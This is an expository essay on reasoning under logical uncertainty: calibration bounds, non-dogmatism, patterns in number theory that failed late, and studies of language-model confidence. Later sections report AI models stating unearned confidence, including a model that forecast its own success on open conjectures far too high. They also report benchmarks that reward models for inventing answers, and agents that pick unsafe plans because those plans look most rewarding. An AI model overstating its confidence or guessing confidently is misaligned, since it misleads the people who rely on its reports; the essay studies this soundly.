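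Sometimes the optimal estimate is a constant. Suppose someone picks a secret number, scrambles it with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, publishes the result and asks how likely a well-chosen bit of the secret is to be 1. If such functions exist, as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time program can do noticeably better than answering 50 percent, even though the person who picked the number knows the bit.

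A fast program can also generate that kind of question together with approximately correct answers, which is the condition for one of Kosoy's two main existence theorems. The estimator in that theorem generates a large set of solved questions, tries every short program on them and uses the most accurate one on the new question. The number of programs grows quickly with their length. There are about two billion programs of at most 30 bits, and Kosoy's recipe would run each on 810,000 solved questions. The other theorem covers any set of questions, but it gives the estimator "advice", a short string for each size that specifies which program to use. Finding that string may take far longer than answering the questions, or may be impossible.

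The program prg shows how much advice can help. Someone who knew the factors of its 600-digit number could use a standard shortcut to find prg(12) with a few thousand multiplications instead of a trillion squarings. An optimal estimator has to match competing programs, including one with the factors written into it. So for the sequence prg(1), prg(2), prg(3), ..., only a nearly perfect estimator is optimal, and the sensible answer of 50 percent is not. Kosoy proves a general result of this kind for problems where each size has only one possible answer. To justify 50 percent by this theory, we would have to vary the 600-digit number as well as the input.

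Optimality is also a statement about large k. The theory gives no value for ε(k) at a particular size, so someone with a seven-digit licence plate can't calculate how far the estimate might fall short. Kosoy also avoids assigning probabilities to arbitrary mathematical sentences, such as "no odd perfect number exists", partly because nobody knows how long a bet on one would take to settle.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) applies a similar comparison with efficient rivals to decisions. It requires an agent to test each efficiently computable hypothesis about its choices infinitely often, and to follow those whose predictions of high rewards prove accurate. This requirement also concerns a long sequence of decisions and does not specify when the agent must start choosing well.

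### How many resolved claims are enough

Someone who already has a reasoner can skip the theory of how to build one and simply check its record. Suppose it gave the same probability to every claim on a long list, and we draw n of them independently at random and settle them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the fraction of true claims in the sample differs from the fraction on the list by t or more:

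chance ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

With t = 0.05 and a 5 percent chance of error, this gives n = ln(40)/0.005, or 738 claims. If the reasoner assigned each of the 738 claims a probability of 80 percent and only 74 percent are true, we can reject with 95 percent confidence the hypothesis that it is calibrated.

However, a reasoner that is wrong by exactly 5 points would fail this check only about half the time. Catching it with 95 percent reliability, and passing a calibrated reasoner with the same reliability, requires a sample fraction accurate to within 2.5 points, which takes 2,952 claims. Checking ten probabilities at once to within 5 points takes 1,199 claims for each. The number of claims needed doesn't depend on how hard they are, so most of the computation goes into settling them.

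The inequality applies to mathematical claims as long as they are selected at random, even though no chance is involved in whether a number is prime. If we draw 738 numbers at random from a list of a million, it applies just as it would to a survey of voters, whose opinions are also fixed before anyone asks. The conclusion then holds only for that list.

The main difficulty is settling every claim we draw. Suppose we draw 1,000 claims that the reasoner rated at 90 percent, and by the deadline we have settled 738, of which 701 are true. About 95 percent of the settled claims are true, so the reasoner looks slightly too cautious. But if half of the remaining 262 claims are true, the overall frequency is 83 percent and the reasoner is overconfident. Without knowing anything about the unsettled claims, we can say only that between 70 and 96 percent of the sample is true. Drawing more claims doesn't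 narrow this range if about a quarter of them always stay unsettled.

Claims with short proofs or small counterexamples get settled first, and a reasoner probably does better on those too. The share of true claims among those settled can be too high or too low, depending on how they are settled. A search through cases can refute a claim like Goldbach's conjecture but can never confirm it, so the only claims of this kind it settles are false. A search for proofs of theorems settles only true claims.

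One way to avoid the bias is to use only claims that a known amount of computing will settle whichever way they turn out, such as whether a number is prime or what prg prints, so that their answers can't affect whether they enter the record. But the reasoner's probabilities are most useful for claims that take more computing to settle than we have, and the record can't include those. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor suggest training a predictor to forecast medium-sized computations from small ones, in the hope that it will also forecast large ones from medium-sized ones. Testing it on medium-sized computations would show whether it can forecast them from small ones, but not whether the step from medium to large works the same way.

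### What remains open about a single statement

A reasoner can satisfy any of these guarantees and still be badly wrong about a particular statement. In a game of a million rounds, an average error of 0.01 allows a total error of 10,000, so the forecaster could give 99.5 percent to 10,000 false claims if its other forecasts were perfectly calibrated. An outcome-indistinguishable predictor with ε = 0.05 could reverse the right answer on 50,000 of a million claims that are equally likely to be drawn and still pass every test. Kosoy's estimators would remain optimal if we replaced the estimate for one number of each size with any value, because a single hundred-digit number contributes so little to the average.

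A guarantee, like a good track record, supports a method's answer to a particular statement only if that statement resembles the claims the guarantee covers. For "prg(12) = 1", the most similar claims would be about runs of the same length from other starting numbers. Completing 738 of these runs one after another would take about 23 years. Completing them in parallel on 738 machines would take eleven and a half days, which is long enough for one more machine to compute prg(12) directly.

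## Certainty that the reasoner has not earned

Certainty is unearned when someone assigns a probability near 0 or 1 without the support of a proof or a tested record of similar judgements. If "prg(12) = 1" turns out to be false, someone who gave it 50 percent has made no mistake, but someone who gave it 99.9 percent probably has, unless they had good grounds for the number. People disagree about whether a record can ever be enough, and it isn't obvious how long it would have to be.

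### Cromwell's law

Under Cromwell's law, a reasonable person gives probability 0 or 1 only to statements that are logically false or logically true. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The reason for the rule is Bayes' theorem, by which the probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e is Pr(h) × Pr(e given h) / Pr(e). If Pr(h) starts at 0, it stays at 0 whatever the evidence, so a Bayesian who rules out a hypothesis can never change their mind about it.

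Taken literally, the law lets a mathematician be certain of any theorem, because every theorem is logically true. Anyone who guessed the output of prg(12) correctly could be certain of it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore extend the law to require that a reasoner avoid extreme probabilities on a mathematical statement until somebody has proved or refuted it. They call this non-dogmatism and trace it to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. For reasoners that can move away from 0 and 1, as the proof enumerator does whenever a proof arrives, the requirement is only that beliefs should not stay at 0 or 1 on statements that have no proof or disproof.

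A second requirement, uniform non-dogmatism, is that a reasoner give positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even if there are infinitely many axioms. A reasoner can fail this requirement while considering each axiom likely. Suppose it gives each axiom of Peano arithmetic 99 percent and treats the axioms as independent. It then gives the first thousand together about 0.004 percent and all of them together zero, so it has ruled out Peano arithmetic.

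Logical inductors needn't satisfy Cromwell's law on any particular day, because the criterion doesn't constrain any finite stretch of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the limit, P_∞(φ) is less than 1 if the theory can't prove φ and greater than 0 if it can't refute φ.

The proof uses a trader with one dollar. It spends 50 cents on a share of φ when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on, always spending half of what it has left. If the price went to 0, the trader would end up with unlimited shares for at most a dollar. Since the theory can't refute φ, some plausible world always makes φ true, and each share is worth $1 in that world, so the trader would exploit the market. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the reasoner that became certain of its inconsistency can't be a logical inductor, even though that reasoner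 is coherent in the limit. Logical inductors also satisfy uniform non-dogmatism, but again only in the limit.

The limiting probabilities can still be extremely close to 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if the theory can't refute φ, the limiting probability of φ is at least C × 2^(−k), where C is a fixed positive constant and k is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes out φ. For a statement that takes 100 bits, this bound is about 8 × 10^(−31) times C, and a probability that small is indistinguishable from zero when making a decision.

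Non-dogmatism also conflicts with the main attraction of logical induction. By provability induction, a logical inductor's price for the nth theorem in a recognisable sequence tends to $1 before the proofs arrive. This is acceptable if non-dogmatism only forbids prices of exactly 0 or 1 before a proof. If it also forbids 99.9 percent, logical inductors break the rule by design, and Hardy broke it when he trusted Ramanujan's formulas. Requiring proof before near-certainty would forbid a kind of learning that seems reasonable.

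### How long a record has to be

The alternative is to allow near-certainty when the record is good enough. If 99.9 percent of similar claims are true, a reasoner with no better information should assign a probability of 99.9 percent.

In the simplest case, it is easy to calculate how many verified claims a reasoner needs to justify near-certainty. If it checks n claims drawn at random from a long list, and one in a thousand on the list is false, the chance of finding no false ones is 0.999^n, which drops below 5 percent at n = 2,995. So if about 3,000 randomly drawn claims all prove true, the reasoner can conclude with 95 percent confidence that at least 99.9 percent of the list is true. Each additional nine requires ten times as many claims, so 99.9999 percent requires about three million.

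A proof about a reasoner's method can sometimes replace a track record as grounds for certainty. The Miller–Rabin test, a standard primality test, uses randomly chosen numbers to look for evidence that a number N is composite. If N is odd and composite, it passes one round with probability at most 1/4, and 20 independent rounds with probability at most about 9 × 10^(−13). A typical odd hundred-digit number has about a 1 in 115 chance of being prime before testing. If it passes 20 rounds, the chance that it is composite is at most about 1 in ten billion. The reasoner has earned its certainty without a proof that this particular number is prime, because a theorem limits how often the test goes wrong.

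The evidence for a mathematical conjecture is usually a long run of confirmed cases, starting with the smallest numbers. For most conjectures, there is neither a random sample nor a proved error rate.

### Two patterns that failed late

Consider a running total that starts at 1 for the number 1, which has no prime factors. Each later whole number adds 1 if it has an even number of prime factors, as 10 = 2 × 5 does, and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number, as 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 does. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that from 2 onwards, the total is never positive.

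George Pólya conjectured that the running total of the Liouville function is never positive after n = 1, and this holds for more than 906 million consecutive numbers. In 1958 Brian Haselgrove proved that the conjecture must fail somewhere, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest counterexample is 906,150,257. From there, the total is positive for most of the numbers up to 906,488,079, reaching a maximum of 829.

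The other pattern concerns π(x), the number of primes up to x. A good estimate of π(x) is li(x), the integral of 1/ln t from 0 to x. Here 1/ln t is the approximate density of primes near t, the same density that gives a hundred-digit number a 1 in 230 chance of being prime. There are 50,847,534 primes up to a billion, and the estimate is too high by 1,701. It is too high for every x ≥ 2 that anyone has checked directly, which suggests that π(x) < li(x) always holds.

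The number of primes up to x, π(x), is smaller than the logarithmic integral li(x) for every x from 2 to 10^19 that has been checked, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often. His proof did not show where this first happens. In 1933 Stanley Skewes, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, proved that the first reversal occurs below 10^(10^(10^34)). Jan Büthe later showed that there is none up to 10^19, and Carter Bays and Richard Hudson found one near 1.398 × 10^316, a figure that later calculations lowered to about 1.397 × 10^316. The first reversal lies between these bounds, so checking every case up to 10^19 would not have revealed it.

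A reasoner that insisted on proof would have avoided both mistakes, but one that used all the evidence could also have been cautious. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that Pólya's conjecture would imply infinitely many exact linear relations among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Few number theorists expected such relations to exist, so from then on there was good reason to doubt the conjecture, even though it held in every case checked.

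### The next case and every case

For both Pólya's conjecture and the prime-counting inequality, the confirmed cases justified near-certainty about a typical case, but near-certainty that every case holds is badly wrong. Counterexamples to Pólya's conjecture make up less than 0.04 percent of the numbers up to 906,488,079. Somebody who drew a number at random from that range and gave 99.96 percent to "the total is not positive here" would have been well calibrated. The prime-counting inequality fails even more rarely. In 1994, Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak estimated that it fails for about 0.00000026 of all x, assuming two unproved hypotheses about zeta functions and using a scale that gives equal weight to each additional digit.

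An old calculation by Laplace shows how far apart the two questions are. Suppose each case holds with the same unknown chance, independently of the others, and that all values of this chance are equally likely at the start. After n cases have held, the probability that the next m all hold is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After n = 906 million confirmations, the next case fails with a probability of about 1 in 906 million, but the next 906 million cases all hold with a probability of only about 50 percent. The probability that the next m cases all hold goes to zero as m grows, so no finite number of confirmations can give the general claim a probability above zero. The uniform requirement rules out this kind of dogmatism.

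Harold Jeffreys proposed fixing this by giving the general law some probability of its own at the start. If we give the law 50 percent and Laplace's assumptions the other 50, then after n confirmed cases the odds in favour of the law are n + 1 to 1. After 906 million cases, just before the first counterexample, the reasoner would be almost certain of Pólya's conjecture. The same evidence therefore gives the conjecture a probability of 0 or nearly 1, depending on what the reasoner assumed before checking any numbers.

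Neither calculation applies here, because the cases aren't independent. Pólya's total changes by 1 at each step, so once it reaches −1,000, the next 999 cases hold automatically. The 906 million confirmations therefore amounted to far fewer independent pieces of evidence, as did the thousands of statements about one digit in the clusters sequence.

A logical inductor's probability for the nth claim, "tri(n) is 0, 1 or 2", tends to 1 as n grows. But if the theory can neither prove nor refute that the claim holds for every n, the limiting probability of the general claim is strictly between 0 and 1, because logical inductors are non-dogmatic.

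To judge a general claim by its record, we would need to know how often similar conjectures turn out to be true after their first billion cases have held. By the calculation above, we would need about 150 settled conjectures, sampled without bias and all true, to support 98 percent confidence in Goldbach's conjecture. Nobody has such a sample. A mathematician may still have good theoretical reasons for that confidence, but the verified even numbers alone don't justify it.

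### The price of an extra nine

Suppose 95 percent of a reasoner's claims are true. Reporting 99.9 percent confidence in them gives it a higher expected penalty than reporting 95 percent, even though both amount to "almost certainly". The table shows the expected penalty under the log loss and the Brier score for several probabilities it might report.

| Reported probability | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
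|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 75% | 0.343 | 0.088 |
| 90% | 0.215 | 0.050 |
| 95% | 0.199 | 0.048 |
| 99% | 0.240 | 0.049 |
| 99.9% | 0.346 | 0.050 |
| 99.9999% | 0.691 | 0.050 |

A reasoner that is right 19 times out of 20 has an expected log loss of 0.199 if it reports 95 percent confidence. Reporting 99.9 percent raises the loss to 0.346, which is slightly worse than reporting 75 percent. Nearly all of the loss at 99.9 percent comes from the one claim in twenty that is false, since 0.05 × −ln(0.001) is 0.345. Each further nine adds about 0.115, so at 99.9999 percent the reasoner scores about the same as one that reports 50 percent for every claim.

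The Brier score hardly distinguishes 99 percent confidence in a false claim from 99.9999 percent, because the penalty is about 1 in both cases. Someone who uses only the Brier score could therefore miss a reasoner's tendency to give probabilities too close to 1. The log loss is the better guide for anyone who relies on very small probabilities of error, for instance when deciding whether a demanding check is worth making.

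In this example, underconfidence adds less to the expected log loss than overconfidence does. If 99.9 percent of the claims are true and the reasoner reports 95 percent, the expected loss rises by 0.046, compared with 0.148 if 95 percent are true and it reports 99.9 percent.

### Reasoning time and confidence in language models

Researchers can measure unearned certainty in language models by setting how much computation a model does before answering and comparing its confidence with its accuracy. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and researchers measure the length of this reasoning in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If more reasoning increases a model's confidence more than its accuracy, the extra confidence is unearned.

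In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) tested two models, DeepSeek R1-32B and s1-32B, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers of up to three digits. The budgets ran from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100. If a model tried to stop early, the researchers appended the word "Wait" to make it continue, and when the budget ran out they forced an answer. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the digits of its answer. The model had to abstain if its confidence fell below a threshold, which was set at 0, 50 or 95 percent.

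With no confidence threshold, the models answered every question, and accuracy rose with the compute budget. With a 95 percent threshold, they answered few questions at small budgets, but with very high accuracy. At larger budgets they answered more questions, sometimes less accurately. R1-32B's average confidence in its correct answers rose with the budget, even though those answers came to include harder problems. Jurayj and colleagues conclude that more computation can help a model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

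The models were also scored under three sets of odds, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of 0, 1 or 20 for an error. At a penalty of 1, both models scored much higher with the 95 percent confidence threshold than when they answered everything. With the threshold, R1-32B also did much better than s1-32B at larger compute budgets, a difference that did not appear in ordinary accuracy. At a penalty of 20, answering has a positive expected score only if the probability of being correct is above 20/21, or about 95.2 percent. These results show that the confidence scores carried useful information, but not that they were calibrated, and 30 problems are too few to verify that answers given with 95 percent confidence are right 95 percent of the time.

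Stated confidence, which is what a user sees, may behave differently. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length. Each model placed its confidence in one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons, including most of those on multiple-choice mathematics. On one set of 1,000 mathematics questions, the Brier score fell from 0.170 for Qwen2.5-Instruct to 0.121 for a reasoning model built on the same base. The count of 33 may not be exact, because the results for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimals on every dataset, which looks like a copying error.

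Yoon and colleagues also tested the models on trivia questions, because better scores on mathematics could simply reflect better mathematics. The two kinds of model are about equally accurate on trivia, but the reasoning models were still better calibrated. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning at eleven points and asked for an answer each time, calibration generally improved as the reasoning went on. The improvement seems to come from considering alternatives and backtracking. After they edited those parts out of one model's reasoning, its expected calibration error on a trivia set rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point didn't reliably help.

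Other experiments found that more reasoning makes calibration worse. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models on questions about science, law, medicine, abstract algebra and general knowledge. The models often stated a confidence above 85 percent when they were wrong, and this overconfidence grew as reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high. Asking the models to look for flaws in their first pass improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) also reports that reasoning before answering raises a model's confidence, most of all in wrong answers.

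Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice!*, asked models to guess how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to statements in the UN climate panel's reports. Increasing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget beyond a modest level led to systematic overconfidence. The best reasoning model matched the scientists' label 48.7 percent of the time, and access to a search engine raised this to 89.3 percent. Since the published reports print the label after each statement, the search may sometimes have returned the answer. The experiment also measured agreement with experts about the strength of evidence, which is different from knowing whether a calculation is right.

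In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), the model gpt-oss-20b considered a few possible answers to a factual question and abstained when it reasoned only briefly. When it reasoned for longer, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" and answered incorrectly. It had looked nothing up in between, so nothing it wrote could count as new evidence about the date.

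This suggests a difference between calculation and recall. More computation on a competition problem can produce a missing step or expose an error, whereas more reasoning about a forgotten date mostly produces more text about the same guess. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Yoon and colleagues found their steady improvement on trivia. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) also reports that the gap in stated confidence between right and wrong answers widened as the reasoning budget grew for every source of questions, though the trends were noisy.

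The findings are easier to reconcile if we separate the effect of reasoning at all from the effect of reasoning more. Yoon and colleagues compared models that reason at length with models that don't, and found no dependable gain from extending the reasoning further. Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning in models that already reason. A moderate amount could well improve calibration while a large amount harms it, but none of the experiments establishes this, because they differ in their questions, models and measures of confidence.

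*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer reasoning tended to go with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence on two sets of difficult questions. But the models decided when to stop, and hard questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so this doesn't show that a larger budget would lower accuracy on a given question. Beyond 10,000 tokens, small models' calibration got slightly worse, while DeepSeek-R1 stayed better calibrated because its confidence fell further.

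### Forecasts about open conjectures

All these experiments used questions with known answers. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, on problems that nobody had solved. The researchers asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. An audit removed 13 entries that were already solved, badly formulated or solved only because of a gap in the wording, which left 87.

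The model's average forecast was 61.7 percent, which implies about 54 successes, but it settled nine problems, or 10.3 percent. Its Brier score was 0.351. Forecasting 50 percent for every problem would have scored 0.25. Forecasting the true success rate of 10.3 percent for every problem would have scored about 0.093, although nobody knew that rate in advance.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Share settled |
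|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The forecasts were far too high, but they ranked the problems in roughly the right order. A randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75 percent included four of the nine successes. Someone with limited computing time would have done better to start with those problems and ignore the percentages themselves.

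Khaitan and colleagues trace many of the failures to the model mistaking a plausible reduction for a proof. On the problem with the 90 percent forecast, for example, the model reduced the conjecture to inequalities that it then couldn't prove. This is a familiar way to become overconfident in mathematics, since the remaining step can be as hard as the original problem.

The way the researchers chose the problems probably exaggerates the result. They asked for problems on which the model had a high forecast, and such a list will contain many of its overestimates even if its forecasts across all open problems were reasonable on average. Some problems were also related, and one argument settled three of them, so there were fewer than 87 separate tests. The model forecast its own success rather than the truth of each conjecture, so it could be overconfident about finding proofs and still be well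 calibrated about which conjectures are true. The researchers also did not fix a compute budget. The result does show that an 80 percent forecast from this model about its own success on such problems is unearned.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

This overconfidence may come partly from how developers test language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines hallucinations, plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the chance of being right is p, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing. A model that maximises its score will therefore guess, however small p is.

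Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. If two models differ only in that one abstains when uncertain and the other gives a confident guess, the one that guesses will rank higher on these tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't change this, because developers will keep optimising for the main benchmarks.

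They propose to state a confidence target t in the question itself and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 95 percent likely to be right gains 0.5 points on average by answering, one at exactly 90 percent gains nothing, and one at 80 percent loses 1 point. (For t = 0.75 the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties for wrong answers in the same way.

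When the target t is stated, one model can do best at every value of t by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds t. A hidden penalty makes the ranking depend partly on each model's guess about how cautious to be. An examiner can check whether a model follows a stated target by asking the same questions with different targets and seeing whether the accuracy of its answers stays above each one.

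The argument applies to logically settled questions as well as to forgotten facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a request to decrypt a message without the key. The answer follows from the message and the method of encryption, but finding it would take far too much computation, so "I don't know" is the right response. A test that gives no credit for that response encourages a model to invent an answer, and would also encourage it to invent an output for prg(12).

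A penalty alone doesn't make a model calibrated. A model that is right 70 percent of the time but acts as if it were 95 percent sure will keep answering at t = 0.9 and lose an average of 2 points per question. With the penalty, its overconfidence at least lowers its score, whereas the same answers would earn an average of 0.7 points per question under ordinary grading.

A single target also can't distinguish 91 percent confidence from 99.99 percent when both exceed it, since the best choice is to answer in either case. Testing for very high confidence requires a higher target, and at t = 0.999 one error cancels 999 correct answers. On a test of a thousand questions, a model that is right exactly 99.9 percent of the time would have about a 37 percent chance of making no errors and scoring 1,000, and about a 26 percent chance of making two or more errors and scoring −1,000 or lower.

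## Acting safely before a proof

An agent often has to decide whether to act before it knows that the action is safe. Suppose it could run a new control program at a water-treatment plant for one day. It has the program's code and the day's inputs, which together determine whether the program will open two valves that must never be open at the same time. But the agent doesn't have time to run a full simulation. Running the program gains 1 unit if it is safe and loses 1,000 units if both valves open.

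Here, safety means a bound on harm. The bound can limit each action's expected harm, which is the chance of failure times the loss, or it can cover everything the agent ever does, for example by keeping the chance of even one serious failure below 1 percent. Neither bound requires proof. Both depend on actual failures rather than the agent's own estimates, since otherwise an overconfident agent would count as safe. The harm from a particular program is already fixed at 0 or 1,000, so its "chance of failure" has to mean the frequency of failure among similar programs, as it did for calibration.

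In 2016 a technical adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, used this idea of safety to criticise MIRI's work on inductive coherence. The adviser wrote that a system that misses some patterns could be perfectly safe if it is well calibrated, while an inductively coherent one might be dangerous with finite compute. Inductive coherence allows a system to be certain of something it hasn't proved, provided that more computing would correct it. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, did not dispute this, but defended the limit results as simple models that fill basic gaps in our understanding of good reasoning.

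If the harm can vary in size, the agent needs an expected value as well as a probability. Garrabrant and colleagues define one for any quantity X between 0 and 1 that logic already settles, such as the harm as a share of the worst possible harm:

E_n(X) = (1/n) × the sum of P_n("X > i/n") for i from 0 to n − 1.

With n = 4, suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 40, 20, 10 and 10 percent to the harm exceeding 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 of the maximum. The expected harm is the average of these probabilities, or 20 percent of the maximum. The more obvious method is to multiply a value from each range by the probability of that range and add the results, but this can give an answer above the maximum if the agent hasn't yet noticed that the ranges exclude each other.

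### The threshold for acting

Let r be the probability that the program is unsafe. The expected gain from running it is

(1 − r) × 1 − r × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001r,

which is positive only if r is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent.

The agent could wait for a proof that the program is safe, act as soon as its estimate of r falls below the threshold, or abstain for now and reconsider after more computation. Waiting for a proof causes no harm if the theory's theorems are true, but it gives up the benefit of every safe program whose proof is too long to find, and there is no general deadline after which the agent can conclude that no proof exists. The table compares the other two policies at different levels of risk.

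| Estimated risk | Expected gain from acting now | Most the agent should pay for a conclusive check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −49.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5% | −4.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.05% | 0.4995 | 0.5 |
| 0.001% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When the risk is above the threshold, the agent wouldn't act without the check, so the check is worth the benefit it might make possible. The agent would act anyway if the risk were below the threshold, so there the check is worth only the harm it might prevent. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the check is worth a hundredth of a unit, and an agent that insisted on a proof that takes a lot of compute would waste effort.

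Most computation is less conclusive. Suppose the agent estimates the risk at 0.5 percent, and an hour's analysis has a 1 in 11 chance of raising the estimate to 5 percent and a 10 in 11 chance of lowering it to 0.05 percent. On average, the estimate stays at 0.5 percent. Running the program at once would lose 4 units on average, and giving up would gain nothing. But if the analysis lowers the estimate, the agent can run the program and expect to gain about 0.5 units, so the hour is worth up to 0.45 units.

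These calculations depend on an accurate estimate of r. Confirming a failure rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 randomly drawn cases without a failure, or about 4,700 if one of them fails. An agent's own report that the risk is below 0.1 percent can't replace this testing, because language models have often overstated their confidence.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that an agent with good estimates doesn't need proofs even for the most consequential kind of action, building or becoming a new agent. His Arbital article *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* challenges MIRI's interest in agents that modify themselves and, with very high probability, keep pursuing the same goal. His argument concerns an agent A that is considering a successor B, which might be a new design or a later version of A.

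1. A shares our values, so its utility function U ranks outcomes as we would.
2. A reasons as well as we do. For any empirical or mathematical quantity, its estimate is as good as ours.
3. The value of U to be expected if B exists is one of these quantities.
4. A therefore won't predictably overestimate or underestimate it.
5. So A gives B's existence the right weight in its decisions, without having to prove anything about B.

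Christiano infers that an AI with our values and well-calibrated beliefs will balance reliability and efficiency correctly "by construction". If no available design is reliable enough, A will recognise this and hold back. Holding back could be a disadvantage if less careful competitors move ahead, but he thinks people could leave the search for more reliable designs to A, which is as good at engineering as they are.

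Steps 3 to 5 are hard to fault, so the argument depends on premises 1 and 2. Premise 1 assumes that somebody has already solved the problem of giving an AI the right values. Premise 2 means only that A will do no worse than people would, and people may be unable to tell a 0.1 percent risk from a 1 percent risk. If the true risk is 1 percent, running the control program loses 9 units on average.

Premise 2 is also much stronger than calibration. It covers every quantity, including the value of whichever plan A chooses, whereas a calibrated agent may be right only on average. Describing beliefs as "well-calibrated" obscures this difference, which matters when the agent chooses among many plans.

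Christiano also considers the worry that designers might leave a valid pattern of reasoning out of A, which would then regard that pattern as an error and design successors that reject it too. He replies that an effective reasoner will come to accept whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, including the laws of arithmetic. This seems right for predictions the agent can check many times, but is less reassuring for those it can check only once.

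### Risks that add up

An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1 percent risk of failure, has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). To keep that chance below 1 percent, the risk of each action would have to be about 1 in 100,000, and confirming that rate would take about 300,000 cases without a failure.

This doesn't show that the agent weighed any single action wrongly. At a risk of 0.1 percent, 1,000 runs of the control program produce an expected 999 units of benefit and one failure, which loses 1,000 units, so the gains and losses roughly cancel. If losses simply add up, the agent's calculation already accounts for the 63 percent chance of at least one failure. The objection does hold for someone who wants a bound on total harm, or who thinks the first failure would be far worse than its weight in the average suggests. For them, an agent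 that checks each action against a fixed threshold isn't safe, however well calibrated it is.

Christiano answers a version of this objection in which an AI improves itself through billions of changes, each of which must be safe. He thinks the number of changes that matter is in the tens. Ten improvements of 30 percent each make a system more than 13 times as productive, and by then it has made the original design work obsolete. Developers can also save up small changes and release them as one package worth 30 percent, which he estimates would slow progress by less than a quarter. When a change brings only a small gain, the old system is nearly as capable as the new one and can easily supervise it.

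If ten redesigns each carry a 0.1 percent risk, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 percent, so the reply greatly weakens the objection for redesigns. It doesn't help with ordinary actions, because a busy agent might take thousands of them a day.

He adds that the failures of related changes are highly correlated. Correlation can greatly reduce the chance of any failure. If 1,000 actions are all safe unless one shared assumption is false, and that assumption has a 0.1 percent chance of being false, then the chance of any failure is 0.1 percent, though all 1,000 actions would fail together. If the failures are instead mutually exclusive, and each has a 0.1 percent chance, exactly one of them is certain to happen. Each action is 99.9 percent likely to be safe in both cases, so an agent that has to keep total risk within a bound also needs probabilities for combinations of claims.

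A good first change is also weak evidence about later ones. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two self-modifying agents that start out identical and make the same first update, which raises their score on four tasks from 1/4 to 1/2. One agent then improves by another 1/4 and the other never improves again, so no test of the first update could distinguish them. The result concerns missed improvements, but a similar construction would work for harm, because a rule that produces safe changes at first can produce an unsafe one later.

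### Choosing the plan that looks best

Suppose an agent rates each of 1,000 plans as 99 percent likely to be safe, and 990 of them are safe. Its ratings are perfectly calibrated. But if the ten unsafe plans look more rewarding than all the others, an agent that chooses the plan that looks most rewarding will always pick an unsafe one, even though a random choice would be unsafe only 1 percent of the time.

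Danger and apparent reward can easily be correlated. A control program that skips a safety check runs faster, and an agent that has misunderstood a plan may overrate both its safety and its benefits. The correlation doesn't have to be perfect to matter. If the apparent rewards of the safe plans follow a bell curve, and those of the unsafe plans follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations, the plan with the highest apparent reward among the 1,000 is unsafe about two times in three.

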